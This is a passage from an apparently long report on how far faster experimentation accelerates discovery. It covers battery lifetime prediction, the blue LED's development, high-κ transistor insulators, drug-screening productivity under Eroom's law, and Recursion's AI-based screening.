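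The protective film on a lithium-ion cell's anode keeps growing slowly, which uses up lithium. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the film's resistance mattered more for predicting cell life in tests at 45 °C, which is consistent with film growth being the main cause of lithium loss in hot cells. A cell that does well in a hot test may still fail in some other way at room temperature.

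Extending the early trend in a straight line is also unreliable, because most of the 123 cells that Zhang and colleagues studied lost capacity steadily at first and then faster. Some gained capacity in the first cycles.

### Predicting battery life from early cycles

Machine learning can also shorten the test. The shape of a cell's voltage curve changes slightly during the first cycles, before the cell loses much capacity, and a model can learn which changes precede early failure. *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* (2026) describes an influential early result in which such a model predicted cycle life with an error of 9.1 per cent on a dataset of 124 commercial cells.

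Those predictions were for cells similar to the ones the model had learned from, but a battery developer needs predictions for new designs. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for the battery maker Farasis Energy, tested whether their model could make such predictions. They trained it only on public data from small cylindrical cells, then applied it to 123 large flat cells from Farasis's development work. These cells covered eight combinations of material and design and lasted between 250 and 1,700 cycles.

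Their method uses a physical model of the cell to estimate 14 internal properties, such as how fast lithium moves through each electrode, and how these change over the first 50 cycles. A second model predicts cycle life from these estimates. The researchers had sorted the cells into 37 groups by design and test conditions, and made these predictions for 26 groups. They then trained a third model on the 26 predictions and used it to estimate the life of the other 11 groups without any measurements on them. The average error over all 37 groups was 7.2 per cent. The researchers estimate that the method would cut the evaluation from 1,333 days to 33.

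The result is impressive, but for the 11 unmeasured groups the third model used only the test conditions, such as temperature and charging speed. It can therefore estimate how a known design will fare under new conditions, but it has no information about a chemistry that nobody has built. Its typical error was also larger for these groups, at 142 cycles against 56 for the others. Zhang and colleagues defined the end of life as 90 per cent of initial capacity, so the study does not test whether the model would predict a sudden decline after that point.

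More recent work uses even fewer cycles. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) predicts lifetime from the first 5, 10 or 20 cycles, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Its method also searches for the "knee", the point at which capacity begins to fall faster. *Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026) used nine cycles to forecast the later charging curves of an iron-chromium flow battery, which stores its energy in tanks of liquid. The error was about 0.7 per cent, but it was measured in voltage and current, which may change little from one cycle to the next, so it is not comparable with a 7 per cent error in lifetime.

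All these methods depend on past ageing tests for their training data, which *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* describes as scarce and highly varied. *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* also points out that a prediction in cycles does not give a life in years. Batteries age even when nobody uses them. The most practical use of early prediction is to drop poor designs after a few weeks while the promising ones continue through the full test. That shortens each round of the search, but a manufacturer that wants measured proof of a ten-year life still has to wait for it.

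### How much time faster synthesis could have saved

Fifteen years passed between Whittingham's cell and Sony's product. The search for the two electrode materials took nine of those years, from 1976 to 1985. If the search had taken no time, the other six years of work could have put the battery on sale in about 1982. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the search alone could therefore have made the project at most 2.5 times as fast.

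Faster synthesis alone would have saved much less time, perhaps a year or two. Petroleum coke was already an industrial product, ethylene carbonate was a known solvent, and Goodenough had identified cobalt oxide by reasoning about voltage. Testing combinations of electrodes and solvents faster could have saved more, possibly most of the five years spent on the anode. These estimates are rough because the dates show when each result arrived, not how the researchers spent the time in between.

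If the battery had been ready earlier, it might also have had few buyers at first. Yoshino says it helped to develop video cameras, mobile phones and laptops. Hardly anyone owned any of these in 1982.

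## Gallium nitride and the blue LED: a known semiconductor that was hard to make

Developers of the lithium-ion battery spent years looking for the right pair of materials. Researchers had a suitable material for the blue light-emitting diode (LED), gallium nitride, by about 1970, but they needed more than twenty years to learn how to make it well enough.

### Why blue light was difficult

A semiconductor is a solid, such as silicon, that conducts electricity less well than a metal. Engineers can adjust how it conducts by adding traces of other elements, a process called doping. Some elements supply extra electrons, which makes the material n-type. Others create holes, places where an electron is missing. Holes move through the crystal like positive charges and make the material p-type.

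An LED joins a p-type layer to an n-type layer. A voltage drives electrons and holes towards each other, and an electron that falls into a hole can give off its energy as light. That energy is roughly equal to the material's band gap, the energy an electron needs to break free and move through the crystal. The band gap E, in electronvolts (eV), therefore sets the wavelength λ of the light, in nanometres:

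E = 1240/λ

Blue light has a wavelength of 445 to 480 nanometres, so a semiconductor needs a band gap of at least about 2.6 eV to emit it. Silicon's is only 1.1 eV. In his Nobel lecture, *Fascinated Journeys into Blue Light*, Akasaki (2014) compared the three candidate materials researchers had in the 1970s.

| Material | Band gap | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon carbide | 3.0 eV | Researchers could already make it both n-type and p-type | Its electrons rarely give off light when they meet holes |
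| Zinc selenide | 2.7 eV | It grows well on gallium arsenide crystals | Weak chemical bonds; no p-type material until 1988 |
| Gallium nitride | 3.4 eV | Tough, and able to emit light efficiently | No matching crystal to grow it on; no p-type material until 1989 |

Blue LEDs made from silicon carbide reached the market first. The US company Cree introduced one in 1989, with an efficiency of 0.03 per cent, according to *Light-emitting diodes*.

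Herbert Maruska and James Tietjen, at the American electronics company RCA, grew the first single-crystal films of gallium nitride in 1969. Two years later their colleague Jacques Pankove made a blue LED from it, but the light was dim because the device had no p-type layer. Theorists meanwhile argued that p-type gallium nitride was impossible. They expected that for each doping atom, the crystal would form a defect that supplied an electron to fill the hole the atom created. RCA ended its project in 1974, and most other researchers had left the field by the end of the decade.

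### A smooth crystal

Growing a large crystal of gallium nitride takes pressures and temperatures like those for making diamond. Researchers instead grew thin films on sapphire, which withstands the necessary 1,000 °C and the ammonia that supplies the nitrogen. But the atomic spacing of the two crystals differs by 16 per cent, and researchers believed that even a few per cent was too much to grow a good film. The films came out rough and full of defects.

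Isamu Akasaki, who had worked on gallium nitride at the Japanese company Matsushita since 1973, noticed tiny high-quality crystals among the bad ones under a microscope and became convinced that a good film was possible. In 1979 he chose to grow it by metalorganic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD), in which gases containing gallium and nitrogen react on a hot surface. Others had hardly used this method for gallium nitride. He then moved to Nagoya University, where his students built the reactor themselves.

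One of them, Hiroshi Amano, describes in his Nobel lecture, *Growth of GaN on Sapphire via Low-Temperature Deposited Buffer Layer* (2014), how he changed the temperature, the gas flows, the arrangement of the tubes and the shape of the sample holder for almost two years without success. Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2016), puts his total at more than 1,500 experiments in a year and a half, or nearly three a day.

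In February 1985 Amano decided to put a thin layer of aluminium nitride on the sapphire first, because a fellow student's crystals containing aluminium looked smoother than his own. Aluminium nitride normally needs more than 1,200 °C, and the ageing heater could not reach that temperature that day. He deposited the layer at low temperature instead, remembering a laboratory discussion about another pair of badly matched crystals, in which a little material deposited beforehand had given the crystal places to start growing. The gallium nitride he grew on top was so clear that he thought he had forgotten to supply the gallium.

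Accounts differ on how this idea arose. Akasaki recalls planning a soft layer between the two crystals, while Amano credits the faulty heater. *The Logics of Materials Innovation* (Lécuyer and Ueyama, 2013) records both versions. Either way, the earlier runs had varied the settings of a process that lacked a necessary step, so more runs of the same kind would probably have failed too.

### A chance finding with an electron beam

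Amano still had to make the film p-type. He doped it with zinc many times, but every sample either hardly conducted or was n-type. While using an electron beam to measure the light from these samples, he saw their blue glow grow stronger and stay stronger. Russian scientists had already reported the same effect. The samples still did not become p-type, but he took the brighter glow as a sign that something in the crystal had changed.

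A textbook graph then suggested that magnesium would work better than zinc. The magnesium compound was expensive and took several months to arrive. Samples doped with it conducted poorly at first, but treatment with the beam made some of them p-type. In 1989 the Nagoya group announced this result and an LED with a true p–n junction, though nobody yet knew why the beam worked.

### Nakamura's mornings and afternoons

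Shuji Nakamura worked at Nichia, a small Japanese maker of phosphors, the coatings that glow in television screens and fluorescent lamps. In 1989 he bought an MOCVD reactor for about two million dollars. It was designed for gallium arsenide, and for several months it produced either no gallium nitride or a black layer instead of a transparent one.

Nakamura decided to modify the reactor. In his Nobel lecture, *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes* (2014), he says that for a year and a half he modified it each morning, then made "a couple of growths" and analysed them in the afternoon. Scientific American's *Blue Chip* (2000) reports four or five samples each afternoon, seven days a week, for about two years. Over 18 months without a day off, he would have made about 1,100 runs at the first rate or 2,500 at the second.

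Nakamura had only one reactor, compared with the BASF chemists' two dozen, so his throughput was low. But his cycle time was one day, so he could base each morning's change on what he had learned the afternoon before.

Nakamura could see at once whether a film had grown and whether it was clear. He also measured how easily electrons moved through it, since defects slow them down. An infrared sensor recorded the growth as it happened by detecting changes in the heat radiation passing through the film. Tsao, Han and colleagues (2015), in *The Blue LED Nobel Prize*, call this record invaluable, and such monitoring is now standard.

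Nakamura's 1990 reactor design used two gas flows, one carrying the reacting gases along the surface of the sapphire and the other pressing them gently down onto it. This improved the films' electron mobility. Films grown directly on sapphire reached 200 square centimetres per volt-second, compared with about 50 at Nagoya. With a buffer layer, Nakamura reached 600, compared with Nagoya's 450. He made the buffer from gallium nitride instead of aluminium nitride, which had contaminated the reactor and spoiled later runs.

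In 1992 Nakamura found that heat could replace the electron beam. Magnesium-doped films also became p-type when heated above about 400 °C in a gas without hydrogen. The ammonia used in growth releases hydrogen, which attaches to the magnesium and stops it from creating holes. Heat drives the hydrogen out, and the beam had worked by heating the crystal locally. Tsao and colleagues explain that the hydrogen had also helped magnesium enter the crystal, because while the two were attached, the crystal did not form the defects that theorists had predicted.

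Lécuyer and Ueyama write that Nichia's group found the heating method by chance, whereas Weerts (2024), in *Out of the blue*, presents it as a reasoned guess that the beam worked by heating the material. The idea was already available, since Gertrude Neumark, a physicist in the United States, had filed a patent in 1988 on removing hydrogen from such materials by heating. The method was much better for factories because an oven can treat many wafers together, while the beam had to treat each area in turn.

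Gallium nitride alone emits ultraviolet or violet light, and a simple junction wastes most of the electrons. Nakamura needed a thin layer of indium gallium nitride between the n-type and p-type sides. Indium narrows the band gap, which makes the light bluer, and the layer also traps electrons and holes so that they meet more often. The share of electrons that produce light is

Bn² / (An + Bn² + Cn³),

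where n is their concentration. The A term counts losses at defects, the B term counts light, and the C term counts losses that matter only at very high concentrations. Suppose that defects take nine electrons out of ten and the C term is negligible. Squeezing the electrons into a layer a twentieth as thick makes n twenty times larger, and the share that produces light rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

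This layer was hard to make because indium boils off at the temperature where gallium nitride grows well, and a difference of a few degrees across the wafer changes the colour. The Nagoya group never got more than 1.7 per cent indium into its crystals. Takashi Matsuoka at the telephone company NTT got more in during 1989, and Nakamura, who had heard him speak about it, grew a good-quality layer in 1992.

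On 30 November 1993 Nichia announced a blue LED with an output of 1.5 milliwatts. A month earlier its competitor Toyoda Gosei had announced one of 0.07 milliwatts. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Shuji Nakamura* (2014), Nakamura calls his LED "almost 100 times brighter" than earlier ones. Its efficiency of 2.7 per cent was indeed 90 times that of Cree's silicon carbide LED.

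### Runs, cycle time or equipment

The number of runs alone does little to explain how researchers learned to make good gallium nitride films. Nakamura got no closer to a good film in his first months of experiments on the unmodified reactor, and Amano's runs failed until he added a new layer.

The short cycle is a better explanation, but Nakamura had it only because he could rebuild the equipment himself. He had spent ten years at Nichia making furnaces and welding quartz tubes, and had assembled an MOCVD system during a year in Florida. Scientific American estimates that a change he made in a couple of hours would have taken a couple of months for other researchers, who had to write a specification and wait for a supplier. At two months per change, he could have tried nine designs in 18 months instead of several hundred.

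Nakamura credits the equipment. In a 2002 talk, republished as *A talk of Shuji Nakamura* (2014), he says that he produced several world firsts within two or three months once the new reactor worked. The Nagoya group had also built its own reactor, so both groups behind the main advances could alter their machines. But Nagoya made good crystals and p-type material without the two-flow design, and Lécuyer and Ueyama argue that Nakamura's main achievement was to turn other laboratories' techniques into manufacturing processes. They trace even his reactor to earlier work by the Japanese researcher Kazuo Tsubouchi. Nakamura's work at Nichia took only four years partly because he started from results that had taken others two decades.

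### Most researchers had chosen zinc selenide

The choice of gallium nitride, which none of these explanations covers, may have mattered more than how anyone ran the experiments. At a Japanese applied physics conference in 1992, Nakamura counted about 500 people at the sessions on zinc selenide and about five at those on gallium nitride, including himself, Akasaki and Amano. The zinc selenide groups must have run far more experiments in total. Some built a working laser in 1991, but their devices wore out quickly, and they abandoned the material after Nichia's LED appeared.

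They had a good reason for choosing zinc selenide. In the semiconductors then used for LEDs, efficiency fell sharply once a crystal had more than about a thousand to a hundred thousand dislocations, or line-shaped defects, per square centimetre. Zinc selenide had fewer than a thousand, and gallium nitride on sapphire had about a billion. Gallium nitride looked hopeless by this measure, but indium gallium nitride shines brightly despite its defects, so the number of dislocations was a poor guide to how well this particular material would perform. One proposed explanation is that the indium is unevenly spread, and electrons settle in the indium-rich spots and emit light there before they reach a defect. Nakamura said in 2014 that the question was still open.

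Akasaki had preferred gallium nitride because he doubted that zinc selenide, with its weak bonds, would last, and he turned out to be right. Nakamura chose gallium nitride mainly because he wanted to publish five papers for a doctorate, which was easier in an empty field, and because he thought a small company could not compete with the large ones working on zinc selenide.

Choosing the right material was not enough, since RCA chose gallium nitride in the 1960s and still gave up. Nichia's LED came 24 years after RCA's first film. Sixteen years passed before anyone grew a good crystal, four more before anyone made p-type material, and another four before the product. For much of those 16 years, hardly anyone was working on the problem. The others had left because they thought the material had no future, so faster experiments would have helped only the few who remained.

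### Hafnium in transistors: a new material for an existing factory

Nakamura could rebuild his reactor every morning because Nichia had no gallium nitride production to disrupt. Makers of computer chips have much less freedom, as they found when they had to replace silicon dioxide.

A transistor in a chip is a switch. A voltage on one electrode, the gate, draws charge into the silicon beneath it and lets a current flow. A thin insulator separates the gate from the silicon, and for decades it was silicon dioxide, which forms when silicon is heated in oxygen. Even with this convenient material, the chip makers Fairchild and Intel spent nearly a decade cleaning up their crystal growth and oxidation before these transistors were as stable as the older type, according to Tsao and colleagues.

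The gate's hold on the silicon depends on its capacitance,

C = κε₀A/d,

where A is the area of the gate, d is the thickness of the insulator, ε₀ is a constant of nature and κ is a property of the insulating material. As engineers shrank A, they made d smaller to compensate. By the early 2000s the silicon dioxide was about 1.2 nanometres thick, only a few atoms, and electrons leaked straight through it. An insulator with a larger κ could be thicker and do the same job. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and hafnium dioxide one of about 20, so a layer of hafnium dioxide can be five times as thick.

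Many oxides have a large κ, and titanium dioxide's is several times that of hafnium dioxide. But titanium dioxide and tantalum oxide react with silicon when hot, and the standard process heated the wafer to about 1,000 °C after the insulator was in place, to activate the doping atoms. Zirconium dioxide, which is chemically almost identical to hafnium dioxide, tended to react with the silicon that chip makers used for the gate. The new insulator also had to block electrons well and form a clean boundary with the silicon, where the current flows. Few candidates met all these conditions, and hafnium-based oxides were the most practical.

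They did not fit the old process perfectly either. They shifted the voltage at which the transistor switched and slowed the electrons below when used under a silicon gate. Metal gates largely solved this, but n-type and p-type transistors needed different metals, and the heating step could spoil the metals' properties. Intel therefore built each transistor with a temporary silicon gate, heated the wafer, and then replaced the temporary gate with metal. Each added step, including depositing and etching the new materials, then needed its own tuning.

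Chip makers had begun looking seriously for a replacement in the 1990s. In 2003, Intel announced working transistors with the new insulator and metal gates. It took four more years to put them into production, in chips with hundreds of millions of transistors each.

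## Drug screening since the 1980s: far more tests, fewer drugs per dollar

Shuji Nakamura developed his blue LED with one reactor and a few samples a day. From the 1980s, drug companies instead bought machines that could make and test hundreds of thousands of molecules, expecting more tests to produce more drugs. Their experience is the best historical test of the claim that experiments limit the pace of discovery, because throughput rose enormously and approved drugs are easy to count.

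### Making and testing molecules in bulk

Chemists used to make new drug molecules one at a time. With combinatorial chemistry, they can make many at once from interchangeable parts. In one version, a chemist divides a batch of tiny plastic beads into 30 portions and attaches a different building block to each. She mixes the beads, divides them into 30 portions again and adds a different second block to each portion, then repeats these steps to add a third. These 90 reactions produce 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 different molecules.

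High-throughput screening tests such collections automatically, either on living cells or on a biological target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Robots put a little of each compound into a separate well on a plastic plate. They add the protein and a chemical that glows or changes colour when the protein is active, and a detector finds the wells where the protein has stopped working. Chemists then make variants of the most promising compounds, and the company tests the best of these in animals before starting human trials.

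Both techniques delivered the speed and savings companies had paid for. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes an estimate that combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Other tools improved even more. DNA sequencing, for example, became over a billion times faster than in the 1970s.

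### Eroom's law

The number of new drugs did not keep up. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Over the whole period, it fell about a hundredfold. Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

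Companies spent more on each new drug, although the number of approvals each year did not fall. The FDA approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until about 2010, according to Scannell's essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. He warns that counting approvals is a crude measure because it treats an approval today as equal to one from the 1960s, and a vaccine that protects billions of people as equal to a slightly better pill. But the drug industry's financial return on its research spending has also fallen since about 2000.

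Eroom's law does not prove that mass screening failed. The decline in drugs per dollar began three decades before the new machines arrived, and it might have been steeper without them. Research spending also includes human trials, so a tenfold cut in the cost of screening saves little if screening is a small part of the total (Amdahl's law).

However, companies also expected a larger choice of molecules to give them better candidates, which should fail less often in trials. Scannell and Bosley report that candidates are instead more likely to fail in trials than they were in the 1970s, and that failures account for most of the cost of a new drug. If too few tests had been the main limit, an 800-fold rise in the supply of molecules should have visibly improved these figures.

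### Four proposed causes and a modest recovery

The 2012 paper proposed four causes of the decline:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on all the good drugs already on sale, many of them cheap. A songwriter would face the same difficulty if listeners could have every Beatles record for nothing and never tired of them.
- The "cautious regulator" problem. Regulators add safety requirements after each scandal and rarely remove them.
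- The "throw money at it" tendency. Companies responded to competition by adding staff and projects, which raised costs.
- The "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a candidate's chances in trials.

Only the last of these directly concerns laboratory testing. Companies had moved from testing compounds in whole animals to testing them on isolated proteins, which are much cheaper to use than animals but much less like a patient.

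The downward trend ended around 2010. Annual approvals then roughly doubled, according to Scannell's essay, whose data end in about 2021. The FDA's drug centre approved 37 new drugs in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, so approvals have stayed high without rising further. This recovery is small compared with the earlier hundredfold fall, and fewer patients are eligible for each new drug than before, partly because more of the drugs treat rare diseases.

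Scannell attributes much of the recovery to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can put the same fault into cells or animals and test drugs on them, then recruit patients who have that fault. This makes the laboratory test more like the disease, but no faster. Modern genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which many genes each have a small effect.

### A model of good and bad tests

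Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to find out how much the quality of a test matters compared with the number of tests. Each candidate in the model has a test score, such as how strongly it blocks a protein, and a true value, which is how well it would work in patients. Both follow a bell curve. The correlation between them, written ρ, is the test's predictive validity. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks candidates exactly as trials in patients would, while one with a ρ of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

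The company keeps every candidate that scores above a threshold. A kept candidate is a true positive if its true value is also above a second threshold, which represents regulatory approval. Otherwise it is a false positive, and the company spends money on it until it fails a later test or trial. The first threshold also measures throughput, because to keep only the top 1 in 1,000, a company has to test about 1,000 candidates for each one it keeps.

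Drug development has several such steps, and their errors compound. Suppose a collection contains A candidates that could win approval and U that could not. After laboratory discovery (D), animal testing (P) and clinical trials (C), the ratio of good to bad candidates is

Q = (A/U) × (TPR_D/FPR_D) × (TPR_P/FPR_P) × (TPR_C/FPR_C).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that a step passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones it passes. Suppose a collection has one good candidate for every 10,000 bad ones, and each step passes half of the good and 5 per cent of the bad. Each step then improves the ratio tenfold, so three steps leave one good candidate for every 10 bad ones. If each step passes 10 per cent of the bad, three steps leave one good candidate for every 80 bad ones.

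Scannell and Bosley varied ρ and the number of tests, and calculated the share of kept candidates that were good. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. In some cases a change of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold change in the number of tests. They suspect that most drug researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

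Extra tests barely helped when ρ was very low, and helped most when ρ was high and good candidates were rare. The search for the ammonia catalyst fits this pattern. Results from BASF's small reactors predicted performance in the factory very well, so thousands of tests were worthwhile.

Several mediocre tests in succession did worse than one good test. In one comparison, a tenth of all candidates were good, and each test kept the top tenth of the candidates it screened. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two successive tests with correlations of 0.7 found one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70. A larger share of the candidates kept by the single test were also good.

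Adding a second test can make the selection worse if its results agree closely with the first test but poorly with results in patients. If an animal test has the same faults as the cell test before it, the same wrong candidates will pass both, and researchers may take the agreement as confirmation.

### Ten times the tests, or a slightly better test

A simplified calculation shows why quality counts for so much. Suppose a company tests N candidates and develops only the one with the highest score. Measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, the best score among 1,000 candidates is on average 3.24 above the mean. Among 10,000 it is 3.85. But the top scorer owes part of its score to errors in the test, so its expected true value is lower:

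expected true value = ρ × expected best score among N candidates.

| Correlation (ρ) | Candidates tested | Expected true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94 |
| 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 × 4.86 = 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 0.4 × 3.85 = 1.54 |

A slightly better test makes up for screening ten times fewer candidates in the first pair of rows, and more than makes up for screening a hundred times fewer in the second. The best score rises very slowly as a search grows because extreme candidates are rare. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests raises the best score by 19 per cent, while improving ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected true value by 20 per cent.

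These are averages, and a company may care more about its chance of finding something exceptional. Suppose only the best 1 in 100,000 candidates would make a successful drug. The top scorer from 10,000 tests at ρ = 0.5 has about a 4 in 1,000 chance of being that good, compared with about 3 in 1,000 for the top scorer from 1,000 tests at ρ = 0.6. The larger search does slightly better here because the true quality of a top scorer varies more when the test is less accurate, which makes an exceptional candidate more likely. The number of extra tests needed to make up for lower accuracy therefore depends on how good a candidate the company needs.

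Real test scores don't have to follow a bell curve either. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

### Evidence from real screens

Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million against isolated bacterial proteins. The early screens were more productive, according to *Predictive validity in drug discovery* by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues. A compound that cures an infected mouse has to enter the body, reach the bacteria and kill them without killing the mouse. A compound that blocks a purified protein hasn't been shown to do any of this, and it may not even be able to get inside a bacterium.

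The comparison is not entirely fair, because researchers in 1930 had almost no competition and could find the easiest drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object to this "low-hanging fruit" explanation in general. They argue that it is circular, because people often judge how easy a discovery was by how quickly it came. Their objection is reasonable, but it does not show that the remaining antibiotics are as easy to find as the first ones.

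Hepatitis C is a cleaner case because the same disease went from almost untreatable to treatable. Researchers could not sensibly search for drugs that act directly on the virus until they could make its genetic material copy itself reliably in laboratory cells. The replicon, the invention that made this possible, gave them a test for screening and improving compounds. Faster screening would not have helped before then because there was no adequate test to speed up.

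In cancer, by contrast, companies have kept using tests that few people trust. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, and Scannell writes that companies had selected them with cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Cancer drugs also have some of the highest failure rates in trials.

He partly blames the way companies earn money from research. A company can patent a new molecule, but it cannot keep the full benefit of a better disease test. Once a trial has shown that a biological mechanism works, competitors can develop their own drugs that target it without having paid for the trial. Companies therefore invest too much in new molecules and too little in finding out whether they will help patients.

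### Stricter rules and better old drugs

Regulation and competition from generic drugs could explain much of the decline, even if the tests got no worse. In Scannell and Bosley's model, both raise the standard a candidate must meet. If a candidate only has to be in the true top 1 per cent, the top scorer from 10,000 tests at ρ = 0.5 has about a 32 per cent chance of success. If regulators or competitors raise the standard to the top 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 9 per cent with the same test.

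Stricter rules make trials larger and more expensive, but they cannot explain why millions of antibacterial tests found so little, because regulators judge a drug only after years of laboratory work.

Regulation may also have lowered the quality of testing. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors tried new compounds on patients much more freely, in ways that Scannell says would cause horror today. These experiments were few and often badly designed, but they showed how actual patients responded. Ending them was right, but it removed the test with the highest predictive validity.

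Competition from generics fits the timing of the decline well. Generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, often sell for about 10 per cent of the original price. They made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90 per cent. Companies found nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new drug in either field has to be much better than a cheap old one. In his OECD essay, Scannell calls this build-up of generics arguably the most important cause of the decline.

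Generics alone do not explain why so many drugs for advanced Alzheimer's disease or spreading cancers fail. These diseases have few good older drugs, and candidates fail because they don't help patients enough. Scannell and Bosley argue that good tests lead to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics and remove the reason to do more research in that field. Reliable tests for drugs that reduce stomach acid, for example, produced such effective medicines that the tests now have little commercial use. Companies then move to diseases for which the tests are poor. On this view, the average quality of the tests in use declined because the best ones had already produced effective drugs and were no longer needed as much.

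This account is plausible, but nobody has measured the decline in ρ. To measure ρ properly, researchers would have to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including those that failed in the laboratory, but patients receive only the few that passed. Even with such data, Scannell and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with confidence. The evidence that throughput was not the main limit is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much of the fall in drugs per dollar came from poor tests.

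### Recursion's millions of cell experiments

AI could in principle increase the number of tests or improve their quality. Scannell expected it to raise the industry's productivity only modestly in the near term. He argued that AI helps most with chemistry, which was not what held companies back, and that algorithms cannot learn to predict results in patients from unreliable laboratory data. Today's AI systems are far more capable than those he was writing about, but that alone does not make the data reliable.

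Recursion, a company in Salt Lake City, has tried to improve the data as well as the algorithms. Its robots can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week. At that rate, they would take about an hour and a half to run 20,000 tests, the number in BASF's 13-year catalyst programme. In a typical experiment, the robots switch off a gene in human cells or add a compound, then stain and photograph the cells. AI software turns each image into a list of numbers that describe how the cells look. If cells with a disease-causing fault look healthy again after treatment, the compound may be worth developing. Using whole cells should make the test more realistic than one on an isolated protein, although cells in a dish still differ greatly from a patient.

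The most advanced result is the drug REC-4881 for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease caused by a fault in one gene, APC. Hundreds of growths, or polyps, form in the bowel and usually lead to cancer. Recursion screened thousands of compounds on cells in which APC did not work. According to Bernama's *Positive Phase 1b/2 Results from Ongoing REC-4881 TUPELO Trial* (2025), the company used the earliest version of its system to find that blocking two proteins, MEK1 and MEK2, could reverse the effects of the fault.

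Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, calls the drug "AI-discovered", while Buntz (2025), in *Recursion's AI-selected MEK drug cuts FAP polyp burden in small trial*, calls it "AI-selected". Buntz's term is more accurate, because the drug company Takeda had already made the molecule and Recursion licensed it after finding a new use.

Twelve patients aged 55 or over had results after 12 weeks of treatment. Their total amount of polyps fell by a median of 43 per cent, and nine of the 12 improved. Recursion's *Positive Phase 1b/2 Results from Ongoing REC-4881 TUPELO Trial* also reports that 12 weeks after treatment stopped, nine of the 11 patients still in the analysis had fewer polyps than at the start, with a median reduction of 53 per cent. The trial had no untreated group, so Recursion compared the results with records of similar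 untreated patients, 87 per cent of whom got worse each year.

These results are encouraging because polyps rarely shrink without treatment. But they come from only twelve patients, and a reduction in polyps does not yet prove that the drug prevents cancer or the need for surgery. Recursion (2025) called the results the first clinical validation of its system. Griffith reports that by November 2026 the company and the FDA had agreed on the design of a Phase 3 trial, which Recursion plans to start in the second half of 2027. The agreement means that the trial could support an application for approval if it succeeds.

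The rest of Recursion's own clinical programme is at an earlier stage, according to the company's May and August reports (Recursion, 2026).

| Drug | Protein it acts on | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| REC-4881 | MEK1 and MEK2 | Phase 2 results; Phase 3 planned for late 2027 |
| REC-1245 | RBM39 | Phase 1, with early safety results |
| REC-617 | CDK7 | Phase 1; results with other drugs due in early 2027 |
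| REC-3565 | MALT1 | Phase 1; first results due in early 2027 |
| REC-4539 | LSD1 | Phase 1; first results due in late 2027 |
| REC-7735 | A mutant form of PI3Kα | Cleared for a first trial, due to start in late 2026 |

REC-617, REC-3565 and REC-4539 came from Exscientia, not from the cell screens. Exscientia was a British company that used AI to design molecules and merged with Recursion in 2024. The table leaves out failures. In 2025 Recursion stopped work on three other drugs, including its most advanced, REC-994, which was meant to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain. Longer-term results for REC-994 did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

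Recursion's best results came from few experiments. The screen that led to REC-4881 covered thousands of compounds, a tiny part of what the company can now test in a week. It worked on a disease with a single known genetic cause, where Scannell would expect a cell test to have high predictive validity. For REC-7735, a cancer drug, chemists needed only 242 compounds and ten months to get from the first promising molecule to one ready for development. AI reduced the number of molecules they had to make, but Recursion does not yet know whether the one they chose works in patients.

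Very high throughput has been more useful for finding new targets. Recursion worked with the drug company Genentech and its parent Roche to switch off genes across the whole genome in human nerve cells and record the effects. After several rounds of further laboratory tests, Genentech has chosen one previously unexplored target from this work. The partners still have to find a molecule that acts on it, and then show that doing so helps patients.

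Recursion is also using AI to plan recruitment for its trials, and says this has helped patients to enrol 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as in comparable past trials. That could shorten recruitment, but not the time needed to find out whether the patients benefit.

By June 2026 Recursion had accumulated losses of $2.3 billion and had no approved drug. It is too early to judge its methods by this record, because human trials alone commonly take many years. Its best chance of a first approval now depends on a Phase 3 trial that has not begun.

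## Protein structures: prediction in place of measurement

Recursion uses AI to interpret cell experiments that its robots still have to run. But AI can often predict a protein's three-dimensional structure without a new experiment. This is the clearest example of how prediction can replace laboratory measurement.

### How biologists measure a structure

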